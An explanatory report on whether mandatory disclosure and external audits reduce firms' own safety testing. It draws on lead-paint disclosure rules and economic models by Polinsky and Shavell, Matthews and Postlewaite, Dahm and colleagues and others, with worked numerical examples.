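# Whether Mandatory External Audits Reduce Firms' Own Information Gathering

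## The question and the value of a test to a firm

In an external audit, an outsider examines a firm with access to information that the public cannot see. Accountants audit company books, inspectors visit drug plants, and the first laws now extend the practice to AI developers. Firms also examine themselves. A chemical plant may check its own discharges, and an AI developer may test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In this report, "own testing" means work of this kind that a firm does voluntarily. Audits and own testing affect each other because an auditor often relies on what the firm already knows, and a firm that expects to hand over its information may choose to gather less of it.

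A landlord in Illinois is about to let a flat built in 1950. Its old paint may contain lead, which is poisonous to children. The US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet, *Lead-Based Paint Disclosure Rule*, explains that, following a 1992 act of Congress, owners of most housing built before 1978 must disclose what they know about lead paint in it before selling or letting it. *Disclosure requirements for sellers and lessors* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that nothing in the section obliges them to conduct any evaluation. Illinois does not require a test either, but a landlord who does test must give the tenant the results, according to Illinois Legal Aid Online, a legal advice site.

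A clean result would give this landlord a modest selling point, but he would have to show a bad one to every later tenant. Congress hoped that buyers and renters would demand lead-free homes and so reward owners who looked for lead. EDF, an American environmental group, writes that this market never appeared and that sellers and landlords have little or no incentive to look for problems.

Displacement means that a firm's own testing falls because a government introduces external auditing or makes it stricter. If the firm's testing rises for that reason, testing and auditing are complements. The landlord has a motive for displacement, but we can't call his case displacement without knowing that landlords tested more before 1992.

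### Four things an audit can do

The word "audit" covers several activities that push own testing in different directions.

An auditor can look for the facts itself. In Illinois, the Department of Public Health may inspect a home for lead after a child's blood shows a single reading of 20 micrograms per decilitre, three readings of 15 to 19, or a reading of 10 if the child is under three. A landlord who expects such a visit has some reason to find the lead first. But an audit can also make a firm more comfortable not testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model an agency that searches products for faults, much as the US Food and Drug Administration searches factories for contamination. When the agency searches and finds nothing, the public trusts the product more, even if the firm never tested it. Dahm and his coauthors call this the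 confidence effect.

An auditor can also compel the firm to hand over what it knows, as the lead rule does. This makes a bad test result more harmful to the firm that holds it, but doesn't affect a firm that hasn't tested. The auditor doesn't have to examine the product to do this. In one variant of Dahm and colleagues' model, the agency can detect hidden results directly without learning anything about the product.

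Checking whether the firm tested at all is a separate task, and the lead rule does not provide for it. Economic models often leave it out. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that the state can discover what a firm knows because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. They rule out having the state tell firms when to test, arguing that it could not do this sensibly without knowing what a test costs each firm.

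Finally, an audit can attach penalties to what it finds, and their effect on a firm's incentive to look for faults depends on what triggers them. A fine for hiding a known fault can only apply to a firm that has looked. If the fine is for the fault itself, it applies whether or not the firm knew, which gives the firm a reason to look early. For example, when the Illinois health department finds a lead hazard, it can order the landlord to deal with it even if the landlord didn't know about it.

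Most real audits combine several of these activities. Two laws that both require "audits" may therefore have opposite effects on firms' own testing, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

### What a test is worth

A firm that is free to choose will run a test if the test is worth more than it costs. To put a number on the worth, let the public's belief be the probability it assigns to the product being safe, and let profit depend on that belief. If everyone will see the result, the value of the information to the firm is

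**E[profit(updated belief)] − profit(prior belief)**

where E stands for the average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The second term is what the firm earns if it leaves the public's belief where it is. Polinsky and Shavell use the same expression, with the expected harm from the product in place of the belief.

Suppose the public believes the product is safe with probability 0.5, and a test would show for certain whether it is. The test is equally likely to move that belief to 1 or to 0.

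If profit is linear in belief, say 100 times the belief, the firm earns 50 without the test. With the test it earns either 100 or 0, averaging 50 again. So the test is worth nothing to the firm, and any firm that has to pay for it will decline.

The answer changes if profit is convex, meaning that it rises more steeply as the belief rises. If profit is 100 times the square of the belief, the untested firm now earns 25 while the tested firm still averages 50, so the test is worth 25.

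The reason is that a rational person's beliefs after seeing a result must, on average, equal the prior. On a straight line, the expected gain from good news exactly cancels the expected loss from bad news, while on a convex curve the gain is larger. A weaker test, which moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, is still worth nothing in the linear case and only 9 in the convex one. With a concave curve, which flattens as belief rises, the test has negative value, and the firm would refuse it even if it were free.

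So the shape of the curve matters a good deal. Dahm and colleagues give a reason to expect it to be convex in medicine. Patients differ in how much a drug helps them, and each buys it only if the benefit outweighs the risk of side-effects. If moderate benefits are more common than large ones, each equal increase in trust brings in more new buyers than the last. They also cite an estimate that the top tenth of new drugs earned 52% of the total present value of all new drugs, which they call suggestive evidence that the market rewards quality at an increasing rate. That description is fair, but the estimate covers only drugs, and a skewed distribution of returns can have other causes.

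Many decisions are all or nothing, and the value of a test then depends more on the customer's initial belief than on the shape of the profit curve. Dahm and colleagues also describe a single customer who buys only if her trust reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and a sale earns a profit of 100, an untested firm sells nothing at a belief of 0.5. A conclusive test comes out well half the time, so it is worth 50. At a belief of 0.7, the firm already has its sale. A test would keep that sale only 70% of the time, so its value is minus 30 and the trusted firm does better not to test.

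Kamenica and Gentzkow give a courtroom version in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the law makes him report everything his investigation finds. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, so she acquits if there is no investigation. An investigation that uncovered the whole truth would bring a conviction 30% of the time, which the prosecutor prefers to no chance of one. A duty to reveal everything therefore does not by itself remove the incentive to investigate.

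### Acting on the result

The discussion so far treats a test as a way to change other people's minds. A firm can also act on the result by fixing, delaying or withdrawing the product.

The test was worth nothing in the linear case, but it becomes valuable if the firm can repair a fault for 20 once it has located it and the public can see that the repair worked. Half the time, the test finds no fault and the firm earns 100. The other half, the firm pays for the repair and earns 80. The tested firm earns 90 on average, compared with 50 for the untested firm, so the test is worth 40, all of which comes from the repair. The test keeps this value even when its results are fully public, but the value shrinks as repair becomes more expensive and disappears if repair is impossible.

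A firm can also act on a test result by changing its price. Polinsky and Shavell prove that a monopolist gains from testing even when it must publish what it learns. It could change its price by exactly as much as the result changes what customers will pay, sell the same quantity as before, and earn on average what it would have earned without the information. Because it can choose a more profitable price than that, it earns more. They find that the monopolist gains even under strict liability, where customers have no interest in the result because the firm compensates them for all harm, however careful it was. The firm learns from the test what its liability costs will be and can set its price accordingly.

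*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies AI systems whose harm to society is uncertain. Under the policy it proposes, a regulator first chooses between releasing an algorithm immediately and trying it in a sandbox, a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it. In the paper, testing serves only to inform this decision. An AI developer that would bear the harm from a bad release has a similar use for its own tests. But one that would release the system whatever the tests showed gains from testing only through its effect on what the public believes.

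### Why silence can be bad news, and when it is not

The formula above assumed that everyone sees the result. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm chooses what to show. Economists usually assume that results are hard evidence, which a firm can hide but cannot forge. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) states that the informed party "can share nothing but the truth although she need not share the entire truth". Two papers from 1981 argue that selective reporting, in which firms publish good results and hide the rest, would fail.

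Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. The box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, the seller knows the number, and the buyers know that he knows. He may say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six.

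Suppose products have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If buyers pay the average, 0.5, for the product of a silent seller, every seller with a better product reveals its value. The remaining silent sellers' products then average 0.25, so those with products worth more than 0.25 reveal their values too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst seller is silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who holds many pieces of data and may conceal any of them. The buyer adopts what he calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. In such a market, a law that compels disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

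Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", and that this is the model's weak point. He suggested that one might instead make the amount of data the salesman holds uncertain and impossible to verify, but left that for others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's later earnings. One of the frictions that later writers take from him is that some managers have no forecast and cannot prove it, so a manager with a bad forecast can pass for one of them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling also fails in several models when the amount of evidence is uncertain and a sender cannot prove that she lacks it.

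How much stays hidden depends on how common ignorance is. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the condition that fixes the threshold below which informed firms keep quiet. If disclosure costs nothing, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share u of firms is ignorant, the threshold t solves

**u(½ − t) = (1 − u)t²/2**

The left side is the amount by which buyers underpay ignorant firms, which are worth ½ on average but sell for t. The right side is the amount by which they overpay informed firms that hide their values. If half the firms are ignorant, t is 0.41, so every informed firm with a value below 0.41 stays silent. If a tenth are ignorant, t is 0.24. As the share of ignorant firms approaches zero, so does t, and unravelling returns.

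Disclosure costs can also keep firms quiet. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives the usual account, in which firms below some threshold find disclosure not worth the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues object that a cost need not stop unravelling, because where very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that firms disclose despite the cost. They also fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that many were negative surprises. Firms therefore do publish some bad news, and a single threshold oversimplifies what they hide.

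The landlord's case fits neither 1981 paper. Tenants have no reason to assume that he knows what is in his paint. If he obeys the disclosure rule, his silence means only that he has not had it tested, so tenants have no reason to think his flat is worse than any other untested flat of the same age.

An auditor who tells the public which firms have tested can eliminate the value of a test to a firm. In the example with half the firms ignorant, a firm that can test in secret expects a price of 0.59 from a conclusive test, because it can show a good result and hide a bad one. Without the test, it gets 0.41. The test is worth 0.17, even though the price is linear in what buyers believe. If an auditor announces who has tested, tested firms can no longer hide bad results and average 0.5. Buyers also pay untested firms 0.5, so the test is worth nothing.

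Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, reach a similar result in a model where both testing and certifying the outcome cost money. When outsiders can watch the testing, the sender may as well learn nothing, and she never certifies anything. When testing is secret and both costs are low enough, she always tests. She would prefer to promise not to test, and outsiders can believe that promise when they can see whether she tests. Where profit is linear in belief and the firm has no use for the result itself, checking whether the firm has tested can increase its testing only if the firm is worse off when found not to have tested.

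## A seller who must publish every test it runs

A law that makes sellers publish their test results also changes what buyers conclude about a seller who publishes nothing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied this effect in a model where testing is free, so cost can't explain why a seller doesn't test. They found that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose", and called this paradoxical.

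### When testing is free

When disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, sellers end up testing and publishing everything. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had not tested, they would pay it the price of an average product. Every seller would then test in secret and publish only a good result, since that would raise its price and hiding a bad one would leave the price unchanged. Buyers expect this, so they take silence as a sign of a bad result, and unravelling follows.

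When a seller must publish every test it runs, buyers can take its silence to mean only that it hasn't tested. Under any other rule, they could suspect it of hiding a bad result, so only mandatory disclosure lets a seller remain ignorant without being penalized for it.

A seller with a concave profit curve wants to remain ignorant. Suppose profit is 100 times the square root of the public's belief that the product is safe, and that belief starts at 0.5. Under mandatory disclosure, an untested seller earns 71 and a tested one averages 50, so the seller doesn't test. Under voluntary disclosure, the seller can't earn 71 by staying silent. If buyers paid silent sellers that much, a seller could test in secret, publish a good result and earn 100, or hide a bad one and still earn 71. Buyers know that any seller would do this, so the seller ends up testing, publishing and averaging 50. It would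 therefore welcome a mandatory disclosure law, because buyers would then believe that a silent seller hasn't tested. With a convex curve, the same seller would test and publish under either rule.

Matthews and Postlewaite show that buyers need not lose when sellers stay ignorant. They consider goods that already exist by the time anyone can test them, so the results come too late to change what firms make. If income has little effect on demand, buyers and firms both prefer the public to be uninformed when extra money is worth more to people whose product is good, and informed when it is worth more to people whose product is bad. A likely reason is that published results make good products expensive and bad ones cheap. That helps a patient who has to pay for a second drug if the first one fails, but hurts someone who needs money most when the product works.

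### When testing costs money

In Joseph Farrell's 1986 model of costly tests, firms hide bad results if the law lets them, and they may gather less information if it doesn't. Polinsky and Shavell examined which rule leaves society better off, a question they say Farrell did not ask.

In the model, each firm makes its own product and doesn't know at first how much harm the product will do. The firm can find out by paying for a test, which costs some firms more than others. Each firm has a market to itself because rivals selling the same product would benefit from its test without paying for it. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but they can't see whether a particular firm has tested.

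A firm with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that found the test too expensive, just as Dye's managers can pass for uninformed. Buyers suspect this, so they pay every silent firm less, but still more than they would pay a firm known to have a bad result.

Write h for the harm from one unit of the product and s for the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. Under mandatory disclosure, the earlier formula for a fully public test applies, with expected harm in place of belief. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes only if h is below s, so a test is worth

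**P(h < s) × (E[profit(h) | h < s] − profit(s))**

A bad result drops out of this formula because the firm that hides it earns exactly what an untested firm earns. The remaining unknown is s, which averages over the two kinds of silent firm:

**s = q × E[h] + (1 − q) × E[h | h ≥ s]**

where q is the share of silent firms that never tested. This is circular, since s depends on how many firms test, which depends on what a test is worth, which depends on s. Polinsky and Shavell prove that a consistent value always exists, and that a test is always worth more under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure.

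The following example, which is not from the paper, illustrates the size of the gap. Buyers' valuations of the product are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and production costs nothing. Harm, h, is 0 or 0.8 with equal odds. If buyers know the harm, a share 1 − p − h of them buy at price p, so the firm maximizes profit by charging (1 − h)/2 and earns (1 − h)²/4. If they don't know it, the harm they expect replaces h in these formulas.

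Under mandatory disclosure, buyers expect harm of 0.4 from an untested product, and the firm earns 0.09. A firm that tests earns 0.25 if the product is harmless and 0.01 if it isn't, which averages 0.13, so testing raises its expected earnings by 0.04 before the cost of the test. If testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, a fifth of firms will test.

Under voluntary disclosure, the consistent value of s is about 0.53. A silent firm earns 0.056, whether it has no test result or is hiding one. A tested firm earns 0.25 half the time and 0.056 the other half, so testing raises its average earnings by 0.097, and about 49% of firms run the test.

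| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm buyers expect from a silent firm | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Profit of an untested firm | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Average profit of a tested firm, before the cost of the test | 0.130 | 0.153 |
| What a test is worth | 0.040 | 0.097 |
| Firms that test | 20% | 49% |
| Firms that publish a good result | 10% | 24% |
| Firms that publish a bad result | 10% | none |
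| Firms that hide a bad result | none | 24% |

If a government replaced voluntary disclosure with mandatory disclosure, testing would fall by more than half. An auditor whose only task was to make firms hand over their results would therefore reduce firms' own testing, even without examining a product.

Most of the extra testing under voluntary disclosure comes from firms trying to avoid the suspicion that they are hiding something. That suspicion lowers an untested firm's profit by 0.034. The right to hide bad results accounts for a smaller part of the extra testing, because it raises a tested firm's average profit by only 0.023.

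The public learns less from the extra testing than the 49% suggests. Under voluntary disclosure, 24% of firms publish a result, compared with 20% under mandatory disclosure, and none of the voluntarily published results identifies a harmful product.

The rule also makes no difference to most firms. Those that can test for less than 0.04 do so with or without it, and those whose tests cost more than 0.097 never test. If testing were free, every firm in this illustration would test even under mandatory disclosure, because its profit curve is convex. Mandatory disclosure reduces testing in both papers, but for different reasons. Matthews and Postlewaite's seller avoids a free test because the result would hurt it on average. Polinsky and Shavell's firms would like to know what a test would show, but many won't pay for one unless they can hide the result.

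### Which rule leaves people better off

Polinsky and Shavell measure social welfare as the value of products to their users, minus harm and the costs of production and testing. They find that either rule can produce higher welfare, and they give an example of each.

In both examples, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and 10% at 7. Harm is either 4 or 6, and a test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half. When the lower harm has a probability of 80%, a test is worth 0.22 under mandatory disclosure and 0.53 under voluntary disclosure, so under both rules only the firms with the lower cost test. The voluntary rule therefore lets firms hide bad results without producing any extra information. Welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary.

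When the probability of the lower harm is only 25%, a test is worth 0.175 under mandatory disclosure. That is slightly less than the 0.2 it costs even firms with low testing costs, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure, a test is worth 0.218, so the firms with low testing costs do test. A quarter of them discover that their product does less harm than people feared, and customers who would have stayed away can buy it. Welfare is therefore slightly higher under voluntary disclosure, at 0.163 compared with 0.15.

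In the example with the 20% and the 49%, mandatory disclosure gives higher welfare, but only because firms spend less on tests. Before testing costs are subtracted, welfare per firm is 0.154 under the voluntary rule and 0.147 under the mandatory one. Sales of harmful products are also about 9% lower under the voluntary rule, even though no firm ever publishes a bad result, because buyers are wary of every firm that publishes nothing. But firms spend six times as much on testing under the voluntary rule, and subtracting testing costs leaves welfare at 0.131 under that rule and 0.143 under the mandatory one.

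Neither rule leads to the ideal amount of testing. In the illustration, 40% of firms would ideally test, but the share is well below that under mandatory disclosure and above it under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when demand is a straight line, as it is in the illustration, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, because a firm that charges everyone the same price can't capture all that its customers gain. When demand isn't a straight line, a test under mandatory disclosure can be worth more to the firm than to society. In the example with the 80% probability, it is worth 0.22 to the firm and 0.18 to society.

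They admit in a footnote that they could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better. So the model gives a firm prediction about the amount of testing but almost no general advice about which rule to adopt. To choose a rule, a legislator would need to know what tests cost and how harm varies across products before the tests were done.

A regulator that could order exactly the right tests could make firms publish everything without discouraging them from looking. Polinsky and Shavell cite the American rules on bicycles and mattresses as limited attempts to require the right tests. Bicycle makers have to test whether the brakes will stop a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for the toxicity of the smoke. Firms decide for themselves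 what else to test.

### Kronman's question and Shavell's answer

The idea that a duty to disclose might discourage people from learning things began in contract law. *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) starts from an apparent inconsistency. Courts sometimes release a person from a contract because he made a mistake that the other side knew about, but sometimes they let the other side keep its knowledge to itself. According to the summary of Kronman's theory in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem* (Schweizer, 2013), the law tends to protect silence about information gained through a deliberate and costly search, but not about information gained by chance.

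Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, give the example of a homeowner who learns from living in his house that the basement floods. On Kronman's view, he should tell the buyer, but information he had deliberately sought would be more like his property. The lead-paint rule does not follow this distinction, because a landlord who pays for a paint test must disclose the result even though he sought it deliberately.

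Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, formalised Kronman's argument and reached a conclusion that favours disclosure duties for sellers. For example, a house might be worth 100 if the ground beneath it is dry and 60 if it is wet, with equal odds. If the buyer knows the ground is dry, he can add an extension worth 20 more than it costs. A survey therefore creates 20 of new value half the time, so it is worth 10 on average to the buyer and seller together.

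Shavell's model assumes that the seller captures all of the buyer's gain. Under mandatory disclosure, an unsurveyed house sells for 80, and a surveyed one sells for 120 or 60, which averages 90. The seller gains 10 from the survey, which is also its total value to him and the buyer, so he commissions one only if it costs less than 10. Under voluntary disclosure, a seller who gets a wet result can stay silent, and buyers can't tell him from a seller who never commissioned a survey. This makes the survey worth at least 20 to him, so he may spend 15 on information worth 10. In this model, the tests that a disclosure duty discourages are those that cost more than their information is worth.

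Shavell finds the reverse for buyers. Someone who suspects that a brass ornament on a market stall is really gold will not pay to have it examined if he must tell the stallholder the result before naming a price. People may make such discoveries only if buyers have the right to keep them private.

Polinsky and Shavell's later result differs because the firm in their model sells to many customers at one price and can't capture the whole benefit of a test. Their model seems to fit a manufacturer better, and Shavell's earlier model someone selling a single house.

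Shavell also assumes that the seller knows no more than the buyer before the survey. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) instead consider a seller who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under it. Under mandatory disclosure, sellers with such a suspicion have a reason not to commission a survey, because buyers can't tell them apart from unsuspecting sellers who also haven't commissioned one. Sellers who are confident of a clean result may pay for surveys of little use just to distinguish themselves from those who suspect a fault. If the main use of a survey is to get a fault repaired, the sellers who would benefit most from one are then less likely to commission it than those who expect a clean result.

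In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure still beats voluntary disclosure, though it is no longer ideal. The ranking can reverse if some sellers face higher survey costs than others, or if the seller can invest in the house before the sale. They also propose an intermediate rule that requires the seller to reveal what he knows, but only after the contract is signed. A bad result then can't lower the price, but the buyer still learns about the water in time to act. Under this rule, sellers investigate more than under ordinary mandatory disclosure but less than under voluntary disclosure.

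Voluntary disclosure is also more fragile than it appears in the models. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that a buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, the voluntary rule becomes a mandatory one. To give sellers a real right to silence, the law would have to let them lie in reply.

### Liability and bargaining

Polinsky and Shavell's results also hold for firms that are liable only for negligence. In their model, such firms take enough care to avoid negligence, so they never pay damages, and their customers worry about harm just as before. Under strict liability, where customers have no interest in the result, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the two disclosure rules are equivalent.

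Under strict liability, firms test equally often whether or not they must publish the results, but that rate can be low. In the illustration, a strictly liable firm earns (1 − h)²/4 just as before, because the harm that used to put customers off is now a cost to the firm. A test is worth 0.04, and 20% of firms run it under either rule. Strict liability removes the reason to hide results, but also the suspicion that drove many firms to test.

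The equivalence weakens if customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. A strictly liable firm then wants to publish even bad results, so that customers take more care and the firm pays less in damages. And if a firm can't afford to compensate everyone it harms, customers care about the test again.

Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, offers a more direct challenge. Shavell gave all the bargaining power to whoever gathers the information. Schweizer lets the two sides share bargaining power and finds a case where a firm gathers more information under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, so a duty to publish would increase testing in that case.

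The case requires that the information matter directly only to the other side, as a machine's safety matters to the factory that will use it and not to the firm that makes it. In the 2013 working paper, Schweizer adds the condition that the deal would not be worth doing without the information. Under mandatory disclosure, a maker that hasn't tested then has no deal and earns nothing, while one that has tested gets its share of any gains the test makes possible. Under voluntary disclosure, the factory can't tell a maker that hasn't tested from one that is withholding its results, so it has to offer both the same terms. If those terms leave the maker some profit, it has less to gain from testing. The proof shows that in this case testing is never higher under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, and may be lower.

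The maker still tests too little under mandatory disclosure, because it pays for the whole test and gets only part of the benefit. With half the bargaining power, it would spend at most 50 on a test worth 100 to the two sides together.

These conditions are fairly narrow. They fit a supplier negotiating with one large customer who refuses to buy an untested machine, but not a shop selling to the public at a fixed price. Even so, they are enough to show that mandatory disclosure doesn't necessarily reduce testing.

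Pavan and Tirole study what happens after the contract is signed and find a cost of disclosure duties that the other models leave out. A party that discovers a problem after signing usually can't prove when it discovered it. If the law punishes anyone who kept quiet before signing, the safest course is to keep quiet afterwards too. The duty can therefore suppress information that a firm already has, as well as discourage it from looking for more. They find that mandatory disclosure is always the best rule for information that arrives without effort, but that it is best for information someone has to look for only under strong conditions.

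### Whether outsiders can see the decision to test

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure leads to extra testing only if buyers can't tell which firms have tested. Suppose that buyers in the illustration can see which firms have tested, but not what they found. Untested firms then earn 0.09 and firms with a bad result earn 0.01, as they would under mandatory disclosure. The test is again worth 0.04, and 20% of firms run it, even though no law requires them to publish anything.

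Pavan and Tirole report a general result of this kind that Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica published in 2017. If gathering information is costly and the audience can see which test the firm chose, requiring the firm to disclose the result does not change the equilibrium outcome. A duty to publish therefore reduces testing only if firms had been testing in secret.

An auditor could cause the same fall in testing without any change in the law. Untested firms in the illustration would like to prove their ignorance, since doing so would raise their profit from 0.056 to 0.09. Polinsky and Shavell assume that such a firm couldn't hire an independent auditor to certify that it never tested, because a private auditor has no way of finding out what a firm knows. They concede that this is in tension with their assumption that the state can find out. If certificates of ignorance were cheap and reliable,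 every untested firm would get one. Buyers would then know that the remaining silent firms were hiding test results, and testing would drop to 20%.

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, visible testing yields no useful information, and they prove that the audience is never better off when it can watch the firm test. They also find that the audience can be better off if the firm must pay to have its evidence certified. If certification is free and testing is secret but costly, then in the only equilibrium the firm gathers no evidence and has that fact certified. A small fee makes it too expensive for firms to keep certifying that they have no evidence, so they go back to testing.

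In *Test Design* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz let sellers choose among several tests and decide what to reveal. The equilibrium is the combination of test and disclosure policy that makes a silent seller's asset look worst, and they expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate the market as a result. According to Whitmeyer and Zhang, visible testing can leave the public with no information in that model too. The two models' predictions differ when testing becomes very cheap. Nearly every seller takes a test if all tests cost the same, as DeMarzo and his coauthors assume. If more detailed evidence costs more, as Whitmeyer and Zhang assume, sellers learn only whether the result is good enough to publish.

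Other kinds of openness can have a similar effect. Onuchic (2022) finds in *Advisors with Hidden Motives* that sellers gather less precise information about a product when buyers can see how much the seller earns from the sale.

All of these models let the seller go to market without testing. Public registries of drug trials make the decision to test visible, but a company that needs trial results to get its drug approved can't respond by running no trials.

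## A firm that an inspector can catch hiding results

Most of the models so far assume that firms obey a disclosure law. In practice, a firm with a bad test result can break the law by pretending to have no result. Dahm and colleagues add an inspector who might catch the firm. The regulator in their model chooses how thoroughly to inspect and how heavily to fine, and they work out how each choice affects the firm's willingness to test.

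### The order of moves

A product is either safe or harmful, and everyone initially believes it is safe with probability q. The firm can run a test, which reveals the truth with probability x and is otherwise inconclusive. The firm can hide a result but can't forge one, and the public can't see whether it has run the test.

The regulator first sets a fine, F, and the probability, ρ, that an inspector will find the fault in a harmful product. The firm then decides whether to test, and either publishes a result or stays silent. If it stays silent, an inspector examines the product and publishes any fault found. The inspector never reports a fault in a safe product. On finding a fault, the inspector also learns what the firm's own test showed. The firm pays the fine if it knew about the fault, but not if it never tested or its test was inconclusive. Finally, the public updates its belief and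 decides whether to buy.

Dahm and colleagues note that a lawsuit, a whistle-blower or a journalist could also play the inspector's part.

### What people infer from silence

A hypothetical example, with numbers that don't come from the paper, shows how the public interprets a firm's silence. Of 100 firms, 50 have safe products, and the firms' test works half the time. If every firm tests and publishes honestly, only the 50 with inconclusive tests stay silent, and half of those have safe products. An inspector who finds a fifth of all faults exposes five of the 25 harmful products, so 25 of the 45 that pass are safe. The public's belief that a product is safe therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.56 when it passes. This rise is the confidence effect, and it grows with the detection probability. If the inspector finds half of all faults, the belief rises to 0.67.

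If firms hide bad results instead, the silent group also includes 25 firms that know their products are harmful. The inspector exposes 10 of the group's 50 harmful products, leaving 65 products, of which 25 are safe. The belief that a remaining product is safe then falls to 0.38. Dahm and colleagues call this fall in trust the scepticism effect. Without an inspector, the belief would fall to 0.33.

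Write b for the belief in a silent firm's product after the inspector has found nothing. If firms publish bad results, it is

**b = q / (1 − ρ(1 − q))**

and if they hide them, it is

**b = q(1 − x) / (1 − xq − ρ(1 − q))**

### When honesty pays

A firm that publishes a bad result sells nothing and earns zero. If it hides the result, it escapes detection with probability 1 − ρ and earns profit(b). With probability ρ, the inspector exposes the fault, and the firm sells nothing and pays the fine as well. It therefore publishes if

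**(1 − ρ) × profit(b) ≤ ρF**

Without an inspector, the right-hand side is zero, so no fine can keep the firm honest. When there is any chance of detection, the smallest fine that keeps it honest is profit(b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ.

Suppose profit is 100 times the square of the belief, the convex curve used earlier, and the inspector finds 20% of faults. If the public expects honesty, a silent firm that passes inspection earns 31, so the fine must be at least 123 to deter hiding. If the public expects firms to hide bad results, the same firm earns only 15, and it keeps hiding them only if the fine is below 59. With a fine between 59 and 123, the firm would hide bad results if the public trusted it and publish them if the public didn't, so it ends up hiding them some of the time, just often enough that hiding and publishing pay the same on average.

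The smallest effective fine also depends on the product's reputation. In a 2017 version of the paper, Dahm and colleagues point out that a small fine is enough when people already expect the product to be bad. A firm whose product people trust has more to lose from a bad result, so the same fine may not stop it from hiding one.

### What a test is worth under inspection

In the paper, a test that gives a conclusive result with probability x costs x times K, so K is the average cost of one conclusive result. The firm tests if K is low enough. Only conclusive results matter, because an inconclusive test leaves the firm in the same position as not testing.

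With probability q, the result is good and the firm earns profit(1). Without the test, it would have earned profit(b), because a safe product always passes inspection. With probability 1 − q, the result is bad. A firm that hides it makes the same sales as an untested firm but risks the fine, so the most it will pay is

**K = q × [profit(1) − profit(b)] − (1 − q) × ρF**

A firm that publishes a bad result never pays the fine. It gives up the sales it would have made if it had not tested and the inspector had missed the fault. The most it will pay is

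**K = q × [profit(1) − profit(b)] − (1 − q)(1 − ρ) × profit(b)**

Scepticism lowers b and so makes a test worth more, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The confidence effect does the opposite by raising b.

The table applies these formulas to the illustration.

| Share of faults the inspector finds | Fine | What the firm does with a bad result | Belief in a silent firm that passes | Highest K the firm will pay |
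|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Hides it | 0.33 | 44.4 |
| 20% | 20 | Hides it | 0.38 | 40.6 |
| 20% | 50 | Hides it | 0.38 | 37.6 |
| 20% | 150 | Publishes it | 0.56 | 22.2 |
| 20% | 300 | Publishes it | 0.56 | 22.2 |
| 50% | 150 | Publishes it | 0.67 | 16.7 |

The highest cost the firm will accept for a test drops most when the firm starts to publish its bad results. If it published them without any inspector, the highest acceptable cost would be 25, the value of a fully public test in the earlier example with the same curve. Going from no enforcement to honest reporting under a 20% inspection rate lowers the highest acceptable cost by 22.2. The duty to publish accounts for 19.4 of that drop, and the inspector's effect on public confidence for only 2.8. At an inspection rate of 50%, the confidence effect accounts for 8.3.

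With no inspector, the firm will pay up to 44.4 for a test if people expect it to test, because they then distrust silence. If they don't expect it to test, it will pay only up to 37.5, because they assume a silent firm has nothing to hide. When the test costs between those figures, the firm may test or not, depending on what people expect. Dahm and colleagues find that their main conclusions hold in either case.

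### Stricter enforcement and less testing

Dahm and colleagues prove that when enforcement is too weak to stop firms hiding bad results, raising either the fine or the detection probability makes a test less valuable. Both changes make it riskier to hold a bad result, and a higher detection probability also raises confidence in untested products. A regulator with weak enforcement therefore pays for inspections and discourages testing without getting honest reports.

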